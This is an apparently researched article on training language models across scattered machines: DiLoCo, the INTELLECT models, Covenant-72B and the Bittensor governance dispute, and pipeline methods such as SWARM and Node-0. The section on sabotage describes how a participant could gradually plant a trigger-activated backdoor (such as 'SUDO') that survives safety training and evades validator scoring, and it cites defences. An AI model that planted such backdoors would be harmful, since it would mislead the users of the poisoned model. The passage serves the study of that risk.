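3. Each subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference is its pseudo-gradient.
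4. The participants average their pseudo-gradients.
5. An "outer step" uses the average to update the shared model, and everyone starts the next round from the result.

With *k* participants, the last two steps are

Δ = (1/*k*) × Σ (θ_old − θᵢ)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

where θ_old is the shared model at the start of the round, θᵢ is participant *i*'s copy after *H* steps, and OuterOpt is the rule for the outer step. The simplest rule subtracts Δ. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two participants move it to 0.90 and 0.80. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.20, the average is 0.15, and the new weight is 0.85, which is just the average of the two copies. With this rule, DiLoCo is the same as federated averaging. Douillard and colleagues got much better results by adding momentum, which makes each outer step continue partly in the direction of earlier ones.

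"DiLoCo: Distributed Low-Communication Training of Language Models" tested the method on a model with 150 million weights, using eight participants and 500 training steps between exchanges. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means it predicts text better). Conventional training with the same data and computing reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as much. The comparison may favor DiLoCo, because the conventional run used a batch eight times the usual size, apparently without retuning the other settings.

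### What extra participants cost

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They tuned each method separately for models of up to 2.4 billion weights and gave both the same total amount of data. The table shows how much DiLoCo changed the model's prediction error, with 30 steps between exchanges.

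| Model size | 2 participants | 4 participants | 8 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million weights | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

The penalty grows with the number of participants and mostly shrinks as the model gets larger. These small percentages matter because prediction error falls slowly even when developers spend far more on training. Epoch AI calculates that going from one participant to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend from eight participants to 10,000 suggests that they would need six times the compute of a centralised run to get an equally good model, though this is a large extrapolation.

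### INTELLECT-1: ten billion weights on three continents

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Prime Intellect and its partners used DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens. The run took 42 days in October and November 2024. Thirty companies and individuals contributed machines in North America, Europe and Asia. The run started with 4 machines and grew to 14 at a time. Each machine was a server with eight H100 cards, so the contributors were donating data-centre hardware rather than spare time on home computers.

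The machines trained for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, between exchanges. They passed their pseudo-gradients around a ring, each adding its own contribution, so no central server had to merge them. The software kept measuring the connections and reordered the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. The median exchange took 103 seconds when all the machines were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were on all three continents. The machines were therefore computing 96% of the time in the American arrangement and 83% of the time in the worldwide one.

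These results depended on connections of 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second. Even at 8 bits per weight, each machine had to send and receive about 10 GB per exchange. By Epoch AI's method, that would take 44 minutes on a 60-megabit home connection, longer than the computing.

Contributors could join or leave during training. A new machine downloaded the current model from one of the others while the rest paused, which took 30 to 60 minutes. Every machine sent a signal every two seconds to show that it was still running, and the software dropped any machine that sent none for six seconds. The run had trouble only when 4 of 12 machines dropped out at once, and the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

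The finished model was about as good as some small models from 2023. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 37.5% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA 7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 35.1% | 78.2% |
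| LLaMA 13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 46.9% | 81.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 45.3% | 78.6% |

It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall came from DiLoCo, because the models were trained on different data and nobody trained a conventional version of INTELLECT-1 for comparison. Fine-tuning later raised its MMLU score to 49.9%, ahead of the chat version of Llama 2 7B. But the team fine-tuned it partly on the outputs of Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B, so that improvement is not evidence for training over the internet.

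### Why reinforcement learning suits scattered machines

INTELLECT-1 learned by predicting existing text. Many developers follow this stage with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is ordinary inference. Each worker downloads the current weights, attempts the problems on its own and returns text, so the workers never exchange pseudo-gradients. These workers also need less memory than machines that train.

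A slow connection still delays the new weights, so some attempts come from an older version of the model. *INTELLECT-2* reports that using attempts from versions up to four steps old did no visible harm in a test on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The trainers could keep working while the workers caught up.

Selecting problems the model can learn from shifts even more of the computing to inference. INTELLECT-2's method compares 16 attempts at the same problem. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model can't learn from the comparison, so the system discards them and has more generated. In the main experiments, the inference workers did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainers.

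### INTELLECT-2: trusted trainers and untrusted workers

To make INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect spent two weeks training QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights, on 285,000 maths and programming problems. Outside workers generated attempts at the problems, trusted validators checked them, and only a trusted cluster could change the weights.

After each step, relay servers sent the 62 GB of new weights to the workers in about 14 minutes. The workers needed another 22 to 29 minutes to produce enough checked attempts for the next step. Together these stages took about as long as two training steps, and the cluster trained on attempts from a model version two steps old, so it rarely had to wait.

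Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines in the INTELLECT-2 run, while the technical report thanks 18 contributors, so some contributors must have run many machines. Most of the 18 are listed under online pseudonyms, and eight of the names also appear in the acknowledgements for INTELLECT-1. The report describes consumer GPUs as capable of the workers' job, but holding the 62 GB of weights would take at least three cards with 24 GB each.

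TOPLOC let the validators check that a worker had used the right model. Other checks covered ways of cheating that TOPLOC would miss:

- **Easy problems.** A formula based on the worker's address, the training step and its number of earlier submissions chose the problems, and the validators could repeat the calculation.
- **Stopping early.** An answer had to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gave a probability of more than 10%.
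- **A cheaper writer.** To catch text that a small model had written, the validators looked for answers with many tokens that the large model found unlikely.

If a submission failed, the system penalised the worker and removed it from the pool. INTELLECT-1 had no comparable protection. Jaghouar and colleagues describe defences against machines that crash, but not against a participant that deliberately sends a false pseudo-gradient. The system would have included it in the average without checking it.

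The gains over QwQ-32B were small:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3% | 66.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4% | 81.5% |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to less than one extra problem solved. The model also did not learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length. The team attributes the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already gone through, which it says left little room for improvement. INTELLECT-2 is therefore much better evidence that strangers' machines can do this training than that the training produces a more capable model.

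### Who made the decisions

Dong and colleagues call INTELLECT-1 an example of "community-driven" decentralisation, in contrast to Meta's training of Llama 3. The community supplied the machines, but Prime Intellect and its partners made most of the decisions.

| Decision | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| What to train on | The project team set the mix of data and changed it near the end | The project team chose the starting model and the problems |
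| Who could take part | Machines had to join a shared private network | Compatible machines could register, then waited for an invitation from a central server |
| How to update the model | The contributors' machines averaged their changes | Prime Intellect's trusted cluster trained the model |
| Whether to release it | Prime Intellect published the weights and data | Prime Intellect published the weights and data |

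INTELLECT-2's technical report describes its network as permissionless. The central server seems to have invited compatible machines automatically, but its operator could have stopped the invitations and could also block a machine from downloading the weights. The team chose central relay servers partly for safety, because workers that exchanged weights directly would have learned one another's network addresses and could have attacked one another. It planned to replace the central coordination with a peer-to-peer system later.

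Contributors could withdraw, and the loss of four machines from INTELLECT-1 showed that a large enough group could disrupt training by leaving. But neither technical report describes a vote on the data or the release, so INTELLECT-1 was a volunteer network rather than a cooperative one. Once Prime Intellect published the weights, neither the company nor the contributors could control who used them.

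### INTELLECT-3 and the return to one cluster

Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in one place, on 512 H200 cards. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion weights, built on the open model GLM-4.5-Air-Base. As with INTELLECT-2, generating attempts and training happened at the same time. INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0% on AIME 2025 and INTELLECT-2 scored 64.9%, but they started from different models, so their scores can't be used to compare the two ways of training.

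Prime Intellect's announcement, *INTELLECT-3*, does not explain why the company moved from scattered machines to a single cluster. It presents the model as a demonstration of the training tools the company offers customers. A single cluster also had practical advantages. At INTELLECT-2's download speed, sending INTELLECT-3's 106 billion weights at two bytes each would take about 48 minutes per update. INTELLECT-3 was also trained on software engineering tasks, which involve running code the model has written, and the INTELLECT-2 team had warned that complex programming tasks would need stronger isolation on contributors' machines.

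The company's business has also changed. In April 2024, Rowe (2024) reported in *Fortune* that it had raised $5.5 million for a decentralised platform where researchers could build open models together. By July 2026 it was running a cloud service for customising open models and had raised another $130 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026). Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) reported that the company claimed more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualised revenue. Its hosted training service, Lab, opened to everyone in May 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. In October it bought the startup Moondream, largely for technology that makes models run faster, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Prime Intellect acquires Moondream,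 a vision AI startup founded in Seattle*. Prime Intellect still rents out cards from many providers through one marketplace, but it now sells computing to customers as a central operator.

### Google's version

Large companies can use the same methods to combine their own data centres. In April 2026, Google DeepMind announced Decoupled DiLoCo, which lets separate groups of chips train without waiting for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The regions were connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, similar to the best links in INTELLECT-1.

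In the original DiLoCo, one slow or broken participant can hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a central synchroniser that avoids this. The synchroniser can update the shared model as soon as a minimum number of groups have reported, even if that number is one. If there is time to spare, it waits briefly for more. It also gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and a group that has failed can rejoin later.

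The team simulated failures among 1.2 million chips, each breaking down about once a year, so a chip failed more than once a minute. With eight independent groups of chips, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work. The figure was 58% for a conventional system that could continue with fewer chips and 27% for one that had to stop for each failure. The team also trained a real 5-billion-weight model under the simulated failures, and it scored close to conventionally trained models on text and image tests.

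Decoupled DiLoCo can also use chips that are free for only part of a run. In one test, quadrupling the number of groups for part of the training cut the total time by 38%, compared with 20% for the conventional method. Volunteer projects also use idle hardware, but here Google owns all the chips and runs the synchroniser, so it can stop the training without anyone else's agreement.

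## Covenant-72B and the dispute over who controlled Bittensor

INTELLECT-1's software averaged every pseudo-gradient it received without checking it, so Prime Intellect had to trust its contributors. In March 2026, the company Covenant AI released Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Anyone could contribute to the model's training without approval, but a validator tested contributions before the network used them.

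Covenant AI organised the training on Bittensor, a network built around a blockchain, which is a public ledger of transactions that many computers store jointly. Bittensor issues a digital currency called TAO and is divided into "subnets", each of which pays participants in tokens for one kind of work. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared the project to a "modern folding@home for AI". Unlike Folding@home's volunteers, who donate their computing, Covenant AI's participants worked for pay. They also had no vote on the model, so the project was neither a volunteer network nor a cooperative one.

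A month after the release, Covenant AI left Bittensor and accused one of its founders of secretly running it.

### One training round

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a training round that works like this:

1. Every participant starts with the same model and trains its copy for 30 steps, which takes 20 minutes.
2. It calculates its pseudo-gradient, as in DiLoCo, and adds 95% of the changes left over from earlier rounds.
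3. It divides the result into blocks of 4,096 values, picks the 64 largest in each block (ignoring plus and minus signs), and stores the rest for later.
4. It rounds each chosen value to one of four levels, which takes two bits, and uploads the values to cloud storage.
5. A validator scores the uploads and selects up to 20.
6. Every participant downloads the selected contributions, averages them and updates its model, so that all the copies match again.

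Steps 2 to 4 are a method called SparseLoCo. For each block,

total = Δ + 0.95 × *e*_old

sent = round(64 largest values of total)

*e*_new = total − sent

where Δ is the pseudo-gradient and *e* is the store of unsent changes. Suppose a value has to exceed 1 to be among the 64 largest, and one weight's change is only 0.3 per round. Its total grows from 0.30 to 0.59, 0.86 and then 1.11, so the participant sends it in the fourth round. Small but consistent changes get through eventually, while random ones tend to cancel out in the store.

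A block of 4,096 values takes up 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits uncompressed. SparseLoCo sends only 64 of those values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position in the block (2¹² is 4,096). That makes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the uncompressed block and about 37 times fewer than with INTELLECT-1, which cut each value to 8 bits. For all of Covenant-72B, SparseLoCo shrinks 291 GB of changes to 2 GB.

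A model can learn well when participants send only 1.6% of the values. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) tested SparseLoCo on a model with 512 million weights and eight participants. Conventional training reached a prediction error of 2.69. DiLoCo reached 2.76 and sent 512 MB per exchange, while SparseLoCo reached 2.70 with 17 MB by sending 3.1% of the values. When SparseLoCo sent only 0.8%, the error rose to 2.79. Covenant-72B's 1.6% falls between these two settings.

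Sarfi and colleagues think SparseLoCo performs so well because the stored changes work like DiLoCo's momentum, carrying part of earlier rounds into later ones. Their experiments support this. DiLoCo's error rose to 2.87 without momentum but stayed at 2.76 when each participant kept its own momentum and regularly cleared the largest values from it, much as SparseLoCo does.

In the Covenant-72B run, communication took an average of 70 seconds per round, so the machines spent 94.5% of each round computing. Lidin and colleagues give this figure for connections limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, which seems too slow for the amount of data. At those speeds, uploading one 2 GB contribution would take 145 seconds, and downloading 16 others would take another eight and a half minutes. The figures would fit much better if the limits were in megabytes per second, which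 is eight times as fast.

Downloads would also become a problem with more participants. Each participant fetches every selected contribution separately, so with 100 contributors, each would download about 200 GB per round.

### How Gauntlet scored contributions

The validator used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had first tried on a model with 1.2 billion weights. The validator measures how well its copy of the model predicts a sample of text, applies a scaled-down version of one participant's contribution, and measures again:

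score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

Here L is the prediction error, θ the current model, Δ the contribution and β a small scaling factor. If the error falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. A contribution that raises the error gets a negative score.

Participants could cheat this test by copying someone else's upload, or by registering twice and sending the same contribution under both names. Gauntlet therefore assigns data to each participant and tests the contribution on both that data and random data. Honest training should improve the model more on the assigned data than on the random data. A copied contribution lacks this advantage, so the participant's score and pay fall over time.

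Scores vary a lot between rounds, and the validator has time to test only some participants in each round (five in the earlier run). It ranks those it tests and enters the results into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which builds a steadier rating over many rounds. It also runs quicker checks on a larger group, and participants lose points if they upload late, use the wrong format or fall more than about three updates behind the shared model.

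In the 2025 version, pay was proportional to the square of the gap between a participant's score and the lowest score, so doubling the gap quadrupled the pay. This encouraged people with many chips to pool them in one strong entry instead of registering several weak ones.

The checks on BeeNet and INTELLECT-2 test whether a worker ran the agreed calculation, whereas Gauntlet tests only whether a contribution improves the model. Participants may therefore use extra data or better settings, and may earn more for doing so. This suits an open competition, but it does not show the validator exactly what a participant did.

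### What sabotage it could miss

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge two remaining risks in their Gauntlet paper, one of which is a single enormous update sent before the validator can lower the sender's score. For Covenant-72B, the software scaled contributions relative to their median size so that no single participant could dominate the average.

The second risk is sabotage that the score does not reveal. A participant could train honestly on its assigned data and also teach the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. The trigger would almost certainly not occur in the validator's small sample of text, so the contribution would still lower the prediction error on that sample and could earn a good score.

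Experiments on smaller systems show that one participant can plant such a behaviour. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split a model with about a billion weights among four machines and let an attacker control one. While the others fine-tuned the model on financial conversations, the attacker repeatedly added a small change to the layers on its machine. The finished model gave safe answers to 80% of dangerous prompts, but to only 6% when the prompt ended with the word "SUDO". Its error on ordinary financial text hardly changed.

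Ersoy and colleagues then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the trigger still worked on more than 60% of them. The same safety training removed the change when the attacker had added it all at once. Sabotage added gradually is therefore harder to remove, and Covenant-72B's many rounds would have given an attacker plenty of time to add it.

In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), participants train small add-ons to a shared model and average them with those of their neighbours. One poisoned participant made its neighbours' models refuse 48 to 63% of prompts containing a trigger. A defence called CHORUS, which lets each participant inspect its neighbours' add-ons before averaging, cut this to at most 2.2%.

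Neither experiment used Gauntlet or trained a model from scratch. In Covenant-72B, a saboteur's contribution would have been one of about 17 in each average, and later training might have erased its effect. There is no evidence that anyone planted a backdoor in the model, but a good prediction score is not evidence that the model is free of backdoors. Lidin and colleagues do not report searching for hidden triggers.

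### A very good result for 2023

Covenant-72B learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight per token, so the run used

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

or about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. The token count is an estimate, as Templar Research, in *Checkpoint-One*, explains, because participants sent only pseudo-gradients and could process more data than the standard software did. (Templar was Covenant AI's earlier name and remained the name of its training subnet.)

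Lidin and colleagues tested all the models below in the same way, without giving them worked examples. INTELLECT-1 scored lower in these tests than in its own team's. Psyche Consilience is another model trained over the internet with approved participants.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2% | 63.7% |
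| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B was a big advance for training over the internet. It roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre using about 1.7 times as much computing. However, its lead on MMLU came from the last 1.3% of its training data, a higher-quality mix that included instructions, code and maths. Before that stage it scored 62.5%, below Llama 2 70B. The comparison therefore depends partly on the choice of data and does not isolate the effect of training over the internet.

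Llama 2 was released in 2023, and by 2026 it was far behind newer models. After fine-tuning, Covenant-72B solved 26.3% of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The year before, INTELLECT-3 had scored 88.0% on the AIME, which is generally harder. Other developers were also working with much larger models. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pre-training a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion weights on shared public machines.

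### What "permissionless" left out

Templar Research wrote that anyone in the world could take part with "no approval process required", but that participants needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, or the equivalent, to be competitive. That is a data-centre server, so BlockEden.xyz's description of participants on "home internet connections" is misleading about who could realistically join.

Lidin and colleagues report that at least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. They call this a lower bound because they counted registrations, which can change owners. But one owner can hold several registrations, so the number of separate people or companies may have been lower than 70. In an average round, 24.4 participants submitted a pseudo-gradient and the validator selected 16.9, so about 135 B200 chips were working on the model at a time.

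Bittensor lets many validators, each of which stakes tokens, score participants, but in the Gauntlet design only the validator with the largest stake supplies the list of selected contributions and the saved copies of the model that newcomers need. When that validator ran out of memory during the Covenant-72B run, some participants lost track of the current model. In the notation of Szeląg and colleagues, μ was 1 for choosing whose work counted, although it was high for ownership of the machines.

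Participants also had to pass all their contributions through storage run by Cloudflare, a commercial company. This avoided the difficulty of connecting strangers' machines directly and gave every upload a reliable time stamp. But an outage at Cloudflare, or a decision by the company to close the accounts, could have stopped the training.

Covenant AI made the main decisions about the model itself. It chose the model's size and training data, extended the training schedule when fewer participants than expected turned up, and reduced the size of each update when progress slowed. It then fine-tuned the chat version on its own. Participants who disagreed could leave.

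### Covenant AI's charges and Steeves's denial

Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced on 9 April 2026 that the company was leaving Bittensor. The network's promise, he wrote, was that no single entity controlled it, and "That promise is a lie." The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reports his charges against Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor. Dare said that Steeves effectively controlled the three-person body in charge of network upgrades and made changes whenever he chose. He also accused Steeves of:

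- suspending emissions (payments of newly issued tokens) to Covenant AI's subnets
- taking away the team's power to moderate its own community channels
- declaring its subnet infrastructure obsolete without consulting anyone
- selling large amounts of tokens during disputes to put the company under economic pressure

Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend emissions, and he denied forcing Covenant AI out, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

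Both men could be partly right, because there is more than one way to cut a subnet's income. As BlockEden.xyz (2025) explains, each subnet has its own token, which people buy by depositing TAO in a shared pool. Subnets that attract more TAO receive more emissions. A large sale of the subnet's token takes TAO out of the pool and lowers the token's price. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 TAO and 100,000 subnet tokens, and trades keep the product of the two amounts constant, a common rule for such pools. Selling 10,000 tokens would lower the price by 17%. Any large holder could do this without special authority, so Steeves's denial that he could suspend emissions does not rule out economic pressure through sales.

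Several owners of other subnets took Steeves's side. Will Squires, whose company Macrocosmos runs three of them, said that Steeves had funded Templar, paid for its first website, written its first incentive system and hired its first team members, as TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* reports. Squires meant this as a defence of Steeves's character. It also shows how much influence one founder had over a supposedly independent project. (Squires and the other owners also had a financial interest in confidence in Bittensor.)

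Bittensor users criticised Dare, too, for leaving without warning the community. BlockEden.xyz reports that he sold about 37,000 TAO, worth $10.2 million, within hours of the announcement, but *Breaking of the Covenant*, in the newsletter TAO Times, describes the holding as subnet tokens worth that amount. The price of TAO fell from $338 to $285 in two hours. Covenant AI had criticised one person's power over the network, but it gave the participants in its own subnets no say in its departure.

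### What the ledger and the documents could settle

Anyone can check some of these claims on the blockchain, which records token sales, payments to subnets and privileged commands. Any command that suspended Covenant AI's emissions should appear there, but neither The Block's first report nor BlockEden.xyz's account of the exit cites one. The blockchain can link a sale to an account, but not always to a person, and it doesn't record who removed a moderator from a chat channel or who persuaded a keyholder to sign.

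Bittensor's own documents help settle who holds formal power. *Governance* states that privileged operations, including software upgrades and rule changes, go through a command called "sudo". The Triumvirate controls this command through a shared account with three keys, all belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, which developed Bittensor. There is no voting on the blockchain.

Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) described a different arrangement, in which a Triumvirate of foundation employees made proposals that needed a majority in a Senate of large validators. The developers later removed the Senate from the software. Formal shared oversight of the network was therefore weaker in mid-2026 than its documents had described 18 months earlier.

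The documents support Dare's broader claim that a small group could change Bittensor without anyone else's consent, but they do not prove that Steeves controlled the other keyholders. On Szeląg and colleagues' two counts, the privileged account had λ = 3, because there were three keys, but μ = 1 if authority is counted by organisation. Three signatures protect against a stolen key or one reckless member, but they give a subnet much less protection in a dispute with the foundation.

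A replacement was still pending in August 2026. Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), only members of an approved group of up to 20 people could make proposals, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to agree. Up to 32 reviewers, drawn from the largest token holders and the owners of leading subnets, would then have one or two days to object. A proposal would take effect unless at least 51% of them voted against it, or 17 reviewers if all 32 seats were filled. The review would add no check until the seats were filled. Participants who only supply computing would get no seats, and neither would people outside the network who might be harmed by a model.

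### After Covenant AI left

Steeves predicted that the exit would produce subnets that "run headless", without an owner in charge. Other participants restarted all three of Covenant AI's subnets from the published code, according to BlockEden.xyz. This suggests that the network did not depend on the company's servers or consent. But Steeves soon became a leading figure in the training subnet, now renamed Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* quotes him announcing its next model, and his name comes first on its technical report.

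BlockEden.xyz reported in April that Teutonic planned to train a model with a trillion weights in mid-to-late May. TAO Daily described that size as a long-term target, to follow models with 1 billion and 30 billion weights. With Covenant-72B's method, every participant would have had to hold the whole trillion-weight model and upload about 27 GB per round. The weights alone would take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each.

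Teutonic instead ran a contest from June to August, described in dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Participants downloaded the current champion model, improved it however they liked and submitted the result. A submission replaced the champion only if it predicted text better by a statistically reliable margin. Of 2,163 challenges, 203 succeeded. The best model has 8.6 billion weights, about an eighth as many as Covenant-72B, and scored 75.3% on MMLU, eight points higher than Covenant-72B. The developers do not name the training datasets or say whether these contained any of the test questions.

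The contest combined successive improvements by different people but did not combine their machines to train one model, so each challenger could be only as large as one participant could train. The contest also offered less protection against a backdoor, because the winner's weights completely replaced the old ones, whereas Covenant-72B averaged each contribution with about 16 others. The developers document no safety training for the model.

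The next step, greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, was also far short of a trillion weights. It was a starting point for participants to train, with 110 billion randomly set weights.

Covenant AI said it would continue its work outside Bittensor, and its researchers published a new version of the SparseLoCo paper in July 2026. Steeves, meanwhile, proposed making subnet owners lock up their tokens for long periods, so that investors would have warning before an owner left. Under the proposal, people who locked up enough tokens could also take over a subnet from its owner. BlockEden.xyz reports that Dare himself had drafted the plan before he left. However, as TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* notes, takeovers would begin only after a further "sudo" transaction, so the three keyholders would decide when to switch them on. ("Const" is Steeves's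 online name.)

As with INTELLECT-1, neither side could withdraw Covenant-72B, because Covenant AI had published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

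## Node-0, Orion-100B and CrowdGPT: training on smaller machines

Covenant-72B's participants needed data-centre servers because data parallelism puts the whole model on every machine. Training also takes much more memory than running a finished model. With AdamW, a common training method, a machine stores four numbers for each weight: the weight, its latest gradient (which shows how to change it) and two running averages based on earlier gradients. At four bytes per number, a 24 GB card can train a model with at most 1.5 billion weights. Extra participants speed up training but do not raise that limit. Cruz points out in *Orion-100B* that any participant could in principle train the model alone, only more slowly.

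Pipeline parallelism gets around this. Each machine holds a few layers, along with their gradients and averages, so many small machines can train a model that none of them could hold alone. But for every batch, they have to send activations forward through the chain and gradients back.

### Why larger models are easier to split

Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, showed that this traffic matters less as models grow. In their simplified pipeline, each machine multiplies two *n* × *n* tables of numbers and sends the result to the next machine. The multiplication takes about *n*³ operations and the result has *n*² numbers, so

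computing ÷ communication ≈ *n*³ ÷ *n*² = *n*

Doubling the width of the layers requires eight times the computing but only four times the data exchanged between machines. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law. Data parallelism does not get this benefit, because its participants exchange changes to the weights, and the number of weights grows about as fast as the computing.

Network delay also matters less than it does for Petals, because a machine can train on one batch while other batches are in transit.

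In SWARM, the system Ryabinin and colleagues built on this idea, several machines hold copies of each stage (a block of consecutive layers), and each batch goes to whichever is likely to finish it soonest instead of following a fixed chain. As in Petals, machines can replace one that disconnects or move to a stage that needs more of them, so training continues as long as every stage has at least one machine. The team trained a model with a billion weights on cheap T4 cards with connections below 200 megabits per second. The model would have had about 13 billion weights if it had not reused its layers.

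### How Pluralis compressed the traffic

Pluralis Research built on SWARM for Node-0, a 2025 run that trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on consumer graphics cards. At that size, the square-cube law was not enough to stop communication from being the bottleneck. In an example from Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, the model represents each token as about 4,000 numbers, so a 4,000-token text produces 67 MB of activations. Sending them to the next machine takes five seconds at 100 megabits per second, while a T4 needs only about 0.3 seconds for the computation. The layers would have to be about 17 times as wide for the computation to take as long as the sending.

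Pluralis therefore designed the model so that its activations would be easy to compress. If a car is on a known straight road, one number, its distance along the road, locates it as well as two map coordinates would. Pluralis's "Subspace Networks" apply the same idea to lists of 4,000 numbers by restricting each layer's output to a small shared subspace, where about 40 coordinates describe it completely. The sender transmits those coordinates, and the next machine rebuilds the full list. This makes the message up to 100 times smaller and cuts the five seconds to 0.05.

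The compression loses no data in transit, but the restriction changes the model. Snewin reports that such models perform about as well as ordinary ones at around 8 billion weights. The restriction is also easy to break by accident. To prevent sudden jumps in the prediction error, the team moved a rescaling step to the end of each block of layers. This step scaled each number separately, which pushed the output outside the subspace, so the team had to fix all the scales at a single value.

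Machines that hold the same layers also have to average their gradients. Pluralis compressed the gradients with PowerSGD, an existing method that approximates a large table of numbers as the product of two thin ones. This reduced the data for one block of layers from about 800 MB to 12.5 MB.

### What 303 participants trained

Node-0 ran for just over three weeks. It used more than 1,700 graphics cards from 303 active participants, many of them with connections below 100 megabits per second. Snewin mentions no payment to participants, so Node-0 was apparently a volunteer network.

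The model processed 36 billion tokens, or just under 20,000 per second on average. The run used about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, 300 times less than Covenant-72B by the same method of estimation. Snewin reports that 78 of the 303 participants contributed more than 10¹⁸ FLOP each, which an RTX 3090 card can do in about eight hours at its rated speed. The other 225 therefore contributed at most 14% of the total, if the team counted operations in the same way.

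The final prediction error was 2.75, which means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 6%. Snewin writes that the error followed that of a comparable run in a data centre, which is good evidence that the method works. It is hard to tell how useful the model is, because Pluralis gives no exam scores. The model was also trained on only about five tokens per weight, compared with 100 for INTELLECT-1.

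Machines dropped out so often that the software was designed to continue training when they did. If one disappeared while the others were averaging their gradients, they kept whatever they had already averaged. In some rounds, a machine could average with only 10% of its peers. Copies of the same layers slowly diverged as a result, so the machines also averaged a sample of their weights every fifth step.

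Pluralis calls the network permissionless, but a central "authorizer" had to admit each machine. The run had only a weak defence against sabotage, which checked that participants were running the right code but did not check their results.

### Orion-100B: 48 rented cards

In June 2026, the Bittensor subnet operator Macrocosmos reported using the same approach for Orion-100B, a model with 100 billion weights. It divided the model into 16 stages and ran three copies of each on 48 separate 80 GB A100 cards in five US data centres. Upload speeds were typically 856 megabits per second. Macrocosmos compressed the activations 64-fold with its own method.

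Cruz estimates that training ran at about 65% of the speed the same cards would reach in a single cluster, and at 82% during a six-hour period when no machine dropped out. These figures seem to exclude the time spent merging the three copies, which took 22 minutes after every 100 minutes of training. With merging included, the overall speed was probably closer to half that of a single cluster.

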